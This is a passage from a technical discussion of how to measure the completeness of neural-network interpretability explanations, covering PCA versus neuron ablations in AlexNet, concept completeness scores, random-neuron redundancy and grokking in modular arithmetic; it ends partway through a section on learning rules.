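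The result also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. *NISP* (2017), a paper on pruning neural networks (deleting neurons to make them smaller), reports that explaining 95% of the variance in the next layer of AlexNet takes 2,234 of the 4,096 PCs. This layer is called fc7 in the paper and fc2 here. Reading those PCs at two minutes each would take about 74 hours, so PCs save far less effort at the 95% threshold.

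The two counts come from different layers, but both could be true of a single layer. If 42 components explain 80% of a layer's variance, the other 4,054 share the remaining 20%. Reaching 95% means explaining three quarters of that remainder, which could bring the total to as many as 3,083 components if the remaining variance is spread evenly. The same layer can therefore look simple or complicated depending on the threshold. There is no particular reason to stop at 80%, because low-variance components can still control the output.

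*NISP* uses its component counts to suggest how many neurons to keep when pruning. In LeNet, a much smaller network, 120 of 500 components reach the same 95%, which suggests that LeNet's layer can lose a larger fraction of its neurons. This approach uses explained variance to predict ablation damage, but pruning is a less severe test than ablation because the network can adapt through further training. In AlexNet, pruning half the neurons in the fully connected layers reduced accuracy somewhat, but more filters in the convolutional layers could make up for the loss.

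### Whether ablation adds independent evidence

In most layers of AlexNet, Dey and colleagues found that ablating the highest-variance PCs lowers accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance neurons. They take this as a second sign that PCs are the more complete basis. But the two ablations remove different amounts of variance. In fc1, removing the top 42 PCs takes away 80% of the variance, while removing that much takes 2,782 neurons. The top 42 neurons must therefore hold less than 39% of the variance, and they hold little more than 1% if the neurons' variances are similar.

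The linear readout from the previous section shows how much damage to expect from this difference alone. Let the readout weights $w$ point in a random direction that has nothing to do with the activations. For any set $S$ of perpendicular directions, the products of different sensitivities average out to zero, and the expected damage from mean ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y'-y)^2\big] = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{d} \sum_{j \in S} \mathrm{Var}(z_j),$$

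where $z_j$ is the activation's deviation from the mean along direction $j$ and $d$ is the number of neurons. The damage depends only on the variance removed and not on the choice of basis. Removing the top $k$ PCs would therefore do more damage on average than removing the top $k$ neurons even if the network had never learned to use PCs for anything.

The reverse-order test has the same problem when used to compare the two bases. Removing all but the top 42 directions leaves 80% of fc1's variance in the PC basis but less than 39% in the neuron basis, so a random readout would keep more of its output with the PCs. The test is more useful within a single basis, where it shows whether high-variance directions matter more than low-variance ones.

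AlexNet's later layers are trained and nonlinear, so the formula is only a baseline. An informative comparison would plot accuracy against the variance removed instead of the number of directions removed. In fc1, this would compare 42 PCs with 2,782 neurons. If the two curves coincided, variance would account for the PCs' whole advantage. If the PC curve fell faster, the network would also be more sensitive to the PCs, or the neurons would be more redundant.

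Redundancy can make a very large difference here. In the earlier example of a layer of 4,096 neurons with one shared signal, suppose that the signal and noise are Gaussian and that the network answers "yes" whenever the average of all the neurons is above its usual value. Mean-ablating the first PC removes 80% of the variance and makes the output constant, so the network does no better than chance. Mean-ablating 3,277 neurons removes the same share of the variance, but the other 819 still carry the shared signal, and the answer stays the same on about 99.5% of inputs. A comparison at equal variance could therefore favour PCs even more strongly than Dey and colleagues' comparison did, or it could show no advantage.

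Comparing the bases separately in each layer, as they did, makes sense because some layers are more fragile than others. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks to Internal Architecture*, perturbed the weights of several convolutional networks, including AlexNet. The higher convolutional layers were surprisingly robust, while the lowest were much more fragile. If accuracy falls faster in conv1 than in conv5, this may reflect the layer's position rather than the quality of the basis.

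Both measures evaluate the subspace that the PCs span, so neither can show that the PCs are the right units for dividing it. Rotating the top 42 PCs among themselves gives 42 new directions that together explain the same variance, and mean-ablating all of them does the same damage. The measures can still support the claim that 42 dimensions are enough for some purpose.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects more broadly to PCA, learned dictionaries and the study of single neurons. It argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model, which are the ones its own computations use. Ablation does involve the rest of the model, but the AlexNet study uses it only after PCA has chosen the directions.

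### Can people read the components?

A basis that needs fewer directions is an improvement only if people can understand those directions. To display a direction, the researchers picked evenly spaced points along it, between the lowest and highest values in the sample, and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. The resulting strip of pictures should change gradually from one end to the other. The AlexNet comparison first appeared in Dey's thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (2021). Dey credits this simpler display with making it possible to study every layer of the network.

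Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two versions of each strip, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which showed a coherent transition. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, participants chose correctly more often with PCs than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

The display itself may favour directions with high variance. Suppose the point on display lies a distance $t$ from the mean along direction $v$, with everything else at its average. The squared distance from an image patch with activation $a$ is

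$$\lVert a - \bar a - t v \rVert^2 = \lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2 - 2\,t\,z + t^2,$$

where $z$ is the patch's own deviation along $v$. Only the middle term depends on whether the patch matches the direction on display. When $t$ and $z$ are both three standard deviations, this term is 18 times the variance along $v$. For a neuron with a 4,096th of the layer's total variance, that comes to about 0.4% of the total, so the choice of patch depends mostly on how close its activation is to the average. For a component with 10% of the variance, it comes to 180% of the total. A strip for a single neuron may therefore look incoherent because the neuron is a small part of the layer, even if its meaning is clear.

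The study also tested a limited kind of understanding. A participant can see that a strip is in order without being able to name what changes along it, and participants did not have to predict what AlexNet would do.

An earlier experiment on AlexNet suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts match individual units in conv5. Rotating the axes at random lowered this count, and larger rotations lowered it further. Because the following layers can undo the rotation, it doesn't change what the network computes, and the drop comes only from the choice of axes. This is compatible with the user study, because neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions and still harder than PCs. The two experiments also define interpretability differently.

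PCs do not always match the properties that a layer responds to. Dey and colleagues (2020) built an artificial set of 28 edge filters that differed in exactly three properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether dark came before light. PCA recovered the spacing and the dark–light order but missed the angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular, recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, 16 PCs covered five of the seven properties they expected to find, while 16 ICA directions covered all seven. They judged these matches by eye and warned of confirmation bias. Even so, PCA described the filters less accurately than ICA in these tests, although its basis explains the most variance.

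*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond neurons: a single unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. The paper discusses learned dictionaries, including sparse autoencoders, as an alternative. PCs can have the same problem, because a component may capture a lot of variance by combining several patterns that tend to occur together.

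### Earlier attempts to predict ablation damage

Before researchers compared neurons with PCs, they used ablation to study which neurons matter. They took the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters have long studied the effects of brain damage. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind used this approach to study how important small groups of neurons are to a network (DeepMind, 2018). They drew cumulative ablation curves for neurons and for whole channels, and found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Researchers therefore first used these curves to compare networks, rather than bases within one network.

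The same experiments tested whether class-selective neurons, such as a neuron that responds mainly to cats, are especially important. The selectivity of a neuron is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. It ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to the damage from ablation. A neuron with an obvious label can therefore make an explanation more appealing without making it much more complete.

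Morcos and colleagues also compared two replacement values in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Clamping channels to zero did less damage than clamping them to their mean. From the earlier displacement argument, one would expect the opposite, because replacing a value with its mean moves the activations less. A possible reason is that zero is a common value after a ReLU. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zero ablation leaves the neuron unchanged on 90% of inputs, whereas mean ablation changes it on every input, even though the average squared displacement is slightly smaller under mean ablation (9 compared with 10).

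Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) repeated the cumulative ablations in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They too found that class selectivity is not a good indicator of performance across a whole network, but within a single layer, more selective neurons tended to matter more. A ranking that mixes layers can hide this relationship, because layers differ in typical selectivity and in how much damage an ablation does.

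Also in 2018, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk plotted ablation curves for directions instead of neurons in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, again to detect memorisation. They ran keep-only tests with fewer and fewer directions, found by PCA and by non-negative matrix factorisation. The second method builds activations only by adding parts together, which suits the output of a ReLU. In deep layers, networks that had memorised their training data needed more non-negative directions to represent similar inputs.

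Training can also change selectivity directly. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty on class selectivity cut the average selectivity of units by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting test accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to near zero, changed accuracy by only 2%. Selectivity also fell in bases chosen to maximise it, so it did not appear to have shifted to other directions. Networks can therefore classify images well without class-selective units, which are the easiest to label.

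*Much Easier Said Than Done* examines what predicts the damage from ablating groups of units in four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Ablating highly selective units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Linear probes are simple models trained to predict the class from the activations, and the units they identified were only weakly related to those that ablation identified. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity was a better predictor of the damage.

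Arithmetic explains part of this result. If a unit is active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 999, so overall accuracy can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, however important the unit is for its own class. Average activity also affects how far zero ablation moves the activations, much as variance does in mean ablation. For a unit whose activation is always either 0 or $h$, the average squared displacement is $h$ times its average activity. Selectivity is not a substitute for sensitivity, though, because it is calculated from activations and class labels without using the later layers.

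## Concept vectors and random neurons with a retrained readout

The ablation tests described so far leave the later layers unchanged. Another way to test a set of directions is to train a new component that uses only those directions, then measure how often it leads to the right answer. Yeh and colleagues based their completeness score for concept vectors on this idea, and researchers have used a similar test to study redundancy between neurons. Such tests tend to give higher figures than ablation because a trained component can use information that the original network does not.

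### The completeness score

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as grass or a cat-like face. Let $\phi$ be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $h$ the part after it and $f$ the whole network. Calculating the score takes three steps.

1. At each position in the input, take the inner product of the activation with every concept vector, set low values to zero and rescale the result to length one. These numbers are the concept scores, $v(x)$.
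2. Train a map $g$ that turns the concept scores back into activations. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units.
3. Run $h$, unchanged, on the rebuilt activations and compare its accuracy with the original network's and with chance.

If $y$ is the correct label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max f(x)\big] - a_r},$$

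where $\sup_g$ means that the best possible map is used. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 50 classes with 90% accuracy, and reaches 81.2% when $h$ receives only what $g$ can rebuild. Chance is 2%, so the score is (81.2 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.9.

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to find concepts. They trained the concept vectors and $g$ together to predict the labels, with a penalty that keeps each concept close to its most similar patches of input and distinct from the other concepts. In their first experiment, each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, but its labels depended on only five of those kinds. Participants looked at the ten patches closest to each of five discovered concepts and named the shape those patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal components and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method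 that clusters image segments. Five shapes picked at random would include 1.7 relevant ones on average, so the result for principal components suggests that the relevant shapes accounted for much of the layer's variance.

On a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts together scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues averaged how much the score rises when a concept is added to each possible subset of the others. Under this rule, the two identical dog neurons described earlier would each get half the credit. The four concepts received 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, although exact values would add up to the full score of 0.97.

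Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every review. This moved the model's average output from 0.516 to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 or 0.678, depending on the concept, where higher means more positive. These changes are better evidence that the original model responds to the concepts than the completeness score is, although a phrase such as "wasting my time" can affect a model in several ways at once.

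### What training the map changes

A keep-only test fills the removed coordinates with fixed or random values, while $g$ can fill them with any values it can compute from the concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give a simpler version of the score that doesn't set low values to zero. In this version, if the concept vectors are perpendicular, $g$ could reproduce mean ablation by restoring the kept coordinates and setting the others to their means, so the best $g$ is at least as accurate as the keep-only test. A low score is strong evidence that the concepts are incomplete, provided that $g$ was trained well, but a high score is weaker evidence that they are complete.

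Suppose neuron A determines a network's answer, and neuron B always has the same value as A but has no outgoing connections. A concept vector along B gets a perfect score, because $g$ can learn to set A to B's value. Yet ablating B doesn't change the network's answer, and keeping only B reduces its accuracy to chance. The perfect score shows that the answer can be recovered from B, even though the network doesn't use B.

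Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ fixed partly so that the score depends on the original model, but a flexible $g$ can remove most of that dependence. If $h$ can output every class, $g$ can classify the input itself and then pass $h$ an activation that produces the chosen class. Because the target is the correct label, $g$ could even fix some of the network's mistakes and push the score above 1. With no limit on $g$, a single random direction could score 1 on a finite sample, since it gives almost every input a different value and $g$ could memorise the label for each value. Limiting the size of $g$ and testing on new inputs prevents this, but the score then depends on which $g$ the researcher chose.

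*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It studies models that predict from labelled concepts and an additional unlabelled channel. A related completeness score measures how much information the channel holds beyond the concepts. However, a model can rely on the channel even when the concepts contain all the information needed for the prediction, so the paper proposes a separate score for how much the model uses the channel.

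### A formula for a single concept

For one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, there is no need to train $g$ at all. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, use the network's own answer as the target instead of the correct label. Let $h(x)$ now be that answer and $c(x)$ the concept, each either +1 or −1. The best achievable accuracy, which is the part of Yeh and colleagues' score that depends on the concept, is then

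$$S = \frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big|\,\Pr(c(x) = \ell).$$

The proof relies on the freedom to choose $g$ described above. The concept has only two values, so $g$ assigns one answer to each, and the best assignment is whichever answer the network gives more often for that value.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 pictures contain stripes, and a network outputs "zebra" for 24 of these and for 7 of the other 70. The two conditional averages are 0.6 and −0.8, so $S$ = 0.5 + 0.5(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.87. Counting gives the same result, because labeling every striped picture "zebra" and the rest "not zebra" matches the network on 24 + 63 = 87 of the 100 pictures.

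The score is easy to calculate because it requires only these four counts, not the network's activations or weights. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a concept the network uses from one that tends to accompany its answer. The score also depends on the chance level. Always answering "not zebra" would match the network on 69 pictures, so an irrelevant concept has $S$ = 0.69. If chance is set at 50%, that concept gets a completeness score of 0.38.

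Feng and colleagues interpret completeness as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. They contrast it with TCAV, an older method that measures how often moving the activation towards a concept raises a class's score. They associate TCAV with whether the concept is necessary. They use "sufficient" and "necessary" to describe how often the concept and the answer occur together. In an ablation study, "necessary" would mean that removing the concept changes the answer.

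### Completeness from the readout weights

The completeness score can also avoid training by using the network's own readout. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a subspace with any number of dimensions. They group activation vectors that lie near a common subspace and use PCA to find a basis for each group. In the last hidden layer, a weight vector $w$ turns the activations into the score for a class. If $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ that lies outside all the concept subspaces, the completeness of the concepts for that class is

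$$\eta_{\mathrm{MCD}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

Damage in a linear readout depends on both variance and squared sensitivity, but explained variance includes only the variance and $\eta_{\mathrm{MCD}}$ includes only the squared sensitivity. The MCD score therefore counts directions with large weights even if the activations never vary along them. Rescaling neurons changes the two measures in opposite directions.

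Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet50 with an improved training procedure. It needed an average of 4.8 subspaces to reach a completeness of 0.5, compared with 146.7 principal components. But each subspace had an average of 44.2 dimensions, or roughly 212 in total, so the principal components used fewer dimensions. The layer has 2,048 dimensions, and 147 random perpendicular directions would cover about 7% of the squared weights on average, so the principal components also accounted for a disproportionately large share of the sensitivity in this layer.

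For the class "beach wagon", five subspaces had a completeness of 0.49 in this network and 0.89 in a ResNet50 with the original training. The network with the lower completeness was slightly more accurate on the ten classes (84% against 80%). A low score may therefore result from evidence being spread over more directions in the network rather than from a poor choice of concepts.

Vielhaben and colleagues also covered the image regions assigned to each concept, starting with the most relevant. They set all the subspace methods and PCA to a completeness of 0.5. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, because only one component matched a substantial part of the object, but with the main subspace method it kept falling as further concepts were covered. Methods with equal completeness therefore differed in how usefully their concepts divided the evidence.

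### Completeness as captured variance

Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that concepts can reproduce a model's predictions while covering only a small part of its activation space. They propose measuring the share of activation variance in the subspace spanned by the concept vectors. This is explained variance under another name, with activations reconstructed by projecting them onto that subspace.

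They applied it to three systems that manage computer networks: one chooses the quality of streamed video, one sets sending rates to avoid congestion, and one detects denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. Each represents its inputs in 3,096 dimensions. The concepts, such as "increasing packet loss", came from an earlier study. The table compares the share of variance captured with the average share for the same number of random directions. That average is the number of directions divided by 3,096.

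| System | Concepts | Variance captured | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 16 | 13.33% | 0.52% |
| Congestion control | 8 | 8.65% | 0.26% |
| Attack detection | 10 | 12.67% | 0.32% |

The concepts capture far more than random directions would, but they leave most of the variance unexplained. Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to the large number of dimensions and propose a second measure. They project the activations and concept vectors onto the top principal components, then find the largest share of total variance those components can hold while the concepts still capture practically all of it. This share is about 76% for congestion control, which they call substantial completeness. For the other two systems, it is about 58% and 63%, which they call moderate, although these two figures are swapped between their text and graph.

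The second measure is seriously flawed because projecting eight vectors onto eight or fewer principal components almost always gives vectors that span the whole reduced space, whatever the original vectors represented. Eight random directions would score just as well. The 76% figure mainly shows that about eight principal components hold 76% of the variance. The eight concepts capture 8.65% of the variance, roughly a ninth as much.

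Niedermayer and colleagues didn't calculate Yeh and colleagues' score for these systems, so they have no measured case where the two approaches disagree. The approaches do disagree on the earlier yes-or-no network with three principal components (variances 100, 4 and 1, readout weights 0, 0.5 and 3).

| Concept vectors | Variance captured | Completeness score | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
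| Components 1 and 2 | 99% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Component 3 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Direction of the readout weights | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 99% missing from the last row is a problem if the explanation is meant to cover everything the layer encodes, but may not be if it is meant to cover only what determines the answer. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overlook low-variance features that are critical to a decision.

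Captured variance does offer some guarantee in the other direction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in rebuilding the activations sets an upper bound on how incomplete a set of concepts can be in reproducing the model's outputs. Like the earlier limit for a linear readout, any such bound depends on how much the later layers amplify errors.

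### Random neurons against principal components

Readouts trained on randomly chosen neurons suggest that the choice of directions sometimes hardly matters. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked random neurons from the last hidden layer of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear readout on them for each of four other image datasets. In a ResNet50, a readout trained on 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of that of a readout trained on the whole layer.

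They also trained readouts on the top $k$ principal components. Random sets of $k$ neurons did worse than these components when $k$ was below about 20% of the layer, but closely matched them above that. The $k$ components with the least variance did much worse than random neurons. $k$ random combinations of all the neurons also did much worse, so the number of dimensions kept doesn't fully explain the result.

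The next table shows the share of neurons that Nanda and colleagues could discard at random while a retrained readout kept at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

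Redundancy depends on the task as well as the network. The same ResNet50 layer can lose 90% of its neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers, which has 102 classes. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last hidden layers, redundancy gradually disappeared, and a layer of eight neurons needed nearly all of them. The strength of dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, made almost no difference, although dropout might have been expected to increase redundancy.

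Nanda and colleagues infer that a large enough random set of neurons captures roughly as much variance as the same number of principal components. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this. The inference would hold if one could estimate the rest of the layer well from those neurons, as in the earlier example with one shared signal. But the two readouts could also perform equally well because both sets contain enough information for the task, even if one set explains much more variance.

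The results also predict ablation damage poorly, because a retrained readout can adjust to the missing neurons and the original network can't. Suppose 100 neurons are all 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and a network answers "dog" when their sum is above 50. Zero-ablating 80 of them leaves a sum of at most 20, so the network never answers "dog". A readout retrained on the remaining 20 can lower the threshold to 10 and always be right.

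Mean ablation would avoid this failure if half the pictures show dogs, because the 80 ablated neurons would add a constant 40 and the sum would still be 60 or 40. But it can't change the weights on the remaining neurons, so if those neurons carry the answer but have no outgoing weight, like neuron B earlier, only retraining can recover it. The results of Nanda and colleagues are therefore compatible with the AlexNet curves, in which removing top principal components from a fixed network usually did more damage than removing top neurons. Nanda and colleagues also trained their readouts for new tasks, so high accuracy doesn't show that the original classifier would stay accurate after the same removal.

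Nanda and colleagues found that discarding more neurons reduced accuracy mainly in a few classes, even after they retrained the readout. A set of neurons that keeps 90% of the average accuracy may therefore be nearly complete for most classes but badly incomplete for the others.

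## Modular addition: a network whose algorithm is known

Nobody can check the completeness figures for AlexNet or ResNet50 against the truth, because nobody knows exactly how these networks classify a picture. Researchers understand small networks trained on modular addition much better. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network uses, then tested their account with both explained variance and ablation. (Neel Nanda, the first author, is not the Nanda who studied random neurons.)

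Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. If $p$ is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For each pair, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, and its answer is the number with the highest score. At first, the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it quite suddenly started to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

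### Adding numbers by rotation

The trained network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies $k$, where $k$ is the number of full turns the angle makes as the number goes from 0 to $p$. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the steps are as follows.

1. The first weights turn $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$.
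2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If the two angles are $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the cosine of their sum is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.
4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies, which gives the logit of $c$.

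Suppose $p$ is 5 and the network has to add 3 and 4. At $k = 1$, each unit is 72 degrees, so the two angles are 216 and 288 degrees. They add up to 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The table gives the score of each possible answer.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
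| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, and the second widens its lead. The lead from one frequency is much smaller when $p$ is 113. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Adding $k = 35$ widens the gap because the same wrong answer scores −0.990 there. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores well at both frequencies, but a third frequency, $k = 52$, lowers its total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

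The task doesn't require these five frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights that solve modular addition using every frequency. In this network, each hidden neuron adds a wave for one number to a wave for the other and squares the result. Squaring produces the wave for the sum and several unwanted waves. The neurons have random phases, constrained so that the unwanted waves nearly cancel across the layer and the useful ones reinforce each other. A wider layer adds more copies of the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation. Ordinary training found weights close to these. Researchers therefore know the general algorithm in advance but have to find the frequencies separately in each trained network.

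### Keeping the waves and removing them

In the network with five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tested ten basis vectors in the space of the 512 neurons, one cosine and one sine direction for each frequency, which they found in the output weights. The activation along each direction should follow a particular wave in $a + b$, and that wave explained between 93% and 98% of the activation's variance. A weighted sum of the five waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance of the logits.

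The 95% figure is more informative because the prediction is specific. If a network gave the right answer a high logit and every wrong answer the same low one, its logits would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, as in the bottom row of the $p = 5$ example. Five frequencies would then explain only about 9% of the variance.

The researchers also chose the ten directions by sensitivity, in the sense used for the linear readout, whereas principal components are chosen by variance. The neurons affect the logits almost entirely through one weight matrix, and the ten directions reproduce that matrix almost exactly. A direction perpendicular to all ten therefore has almost no effect on the logits, however much the activations vary along it. One would expect ablation to support a choice made this way, and the results did support it.

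| What the researchers kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.00000024 |
| Neuron activations along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Neuron activations perpendicular to the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Keeping only those directions halves the loss, which suggests that the rest of the activations slightly interferes with the answer. This improvement has no practical importance because the intact network already gives the wrong answers a combined probability of only about one in four million. The damage from removing the directions is much stronger evidence. Four other training runs, each with three or four key frequencies, gave similar results. Removing these frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

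Nanda and colleagues turned the two tests into measures they could track during training. Restricted loss, a keep-only test, is the loss when the logits contain only a constant and the waves in $a + b$ at the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits contain everything except the key frequencies. The two measures changed at different times.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss |
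|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat on both |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly on test pairs |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training pairs, so removing the key frequencies does little harm. In the second, it gradually builds the rotation algorithm and relies more on the key frequencies, although ordinary loss does not change. The memorised part of the logits gives wrong answers on new pairs. Restricted loss leaves that part out, so it improves before test loss does. In the third phase, weight decay removes the memorised part.

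Both measures edit the logits, the network's final output, so no later layers can respond abnormally to an unusual activation, and the spoofing problem described earlier doesn't arise. But editing the output can't show how the network produced it. The evidence for that comes from the neurons. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formula that the algorithm predicts, the loss rose by only 3%.

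The key frequencies did not always explain this much of the logit variance. Nanda and colleagues trained another network on 80% of the pairs and identified two key frequencies, which explained only 63.9% of the variance. In a network trained on 70% of the pairs, three key frequencies explained 99.0%. Both networks had a test accuracy above 99.95%. Accuracy is a lenient test here because even a single perfect wave is highest at the right answer, so it would be right on every pair while leading the nearest wrong answer by less than 0.002.

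### Subtraction needs more than its key frequencies

Subtracting $b$ modulo $p$ is the same as adding $p - b$, so a network could subtract with the rotation algorithm by turning the second angle the other way. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using one-layer transformers and $p = 97$. For addition, removing any frequency outside the key set did no noticeable harm, but for subtraction, several such frequencies raised the loss when removed. The researchers call these "dependent" frequencies.

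A frequency counted as dependent if the loss rose by more than one billionth, which is a very low threshold. The more serious problem appeared when the researchers split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a remainder they could not attribute to any frequency.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.00000010 | 0.00000013 |
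| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 0.00000005 | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 0.00000010 | 0.0000053 |
| Other frequencies and remainder | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The key frequencies are necessary for both tasks but sufficient only for addition. In subtraction, a restricted loss of 0.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 49% on the right answer, down from almost 100% before the restriction. An explanation of subtraction that listed only the key frequencies would look complete in a removal test but fail the keep-only test.

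Furuta and colleagues conclude that subtraction depends subtly on frequencies outside the key set. In their results, however, the remainder appears to matter much more. Dropping only the other frequencies raises the loss about fortyfold but leaves it tiny, whereas dropping only the remainder raises it to 0.56. Adding every missing frequency to the explanation would therefore leave most of the gap, because part of what the network uses doesn't have the form of these waves. The two missing parts are also partly redundant, since dropping the other frequencies adds almost nothing to the loss while the remainder is present, but adds 0.16 once the remainder is gone.

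Multiplication shows how much these results depend on the choice of waves. Furuta and colleagues found that a network trained to multiply used all the frequencies about equally, so no short list of key frequencies would explain it. But multiplication modulo a prime can be turned into addition. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, so multiplying any two of them amounts to adding their exponents. A sine and cosine pair drawn in the order of the exponents has the same total strength at every ordinary frequency. The multiplication network may therefore use only a few waves in that order and still appear to use all the ordinary frequencies about equally.

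### The same algorithm under different learning rules

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied how the training method affects the resulting network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, a task with 15 possible frequencies. Their reference network used backpropagation with Adam, a standard combination. A second version rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron in the first layer. A third used deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards a target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

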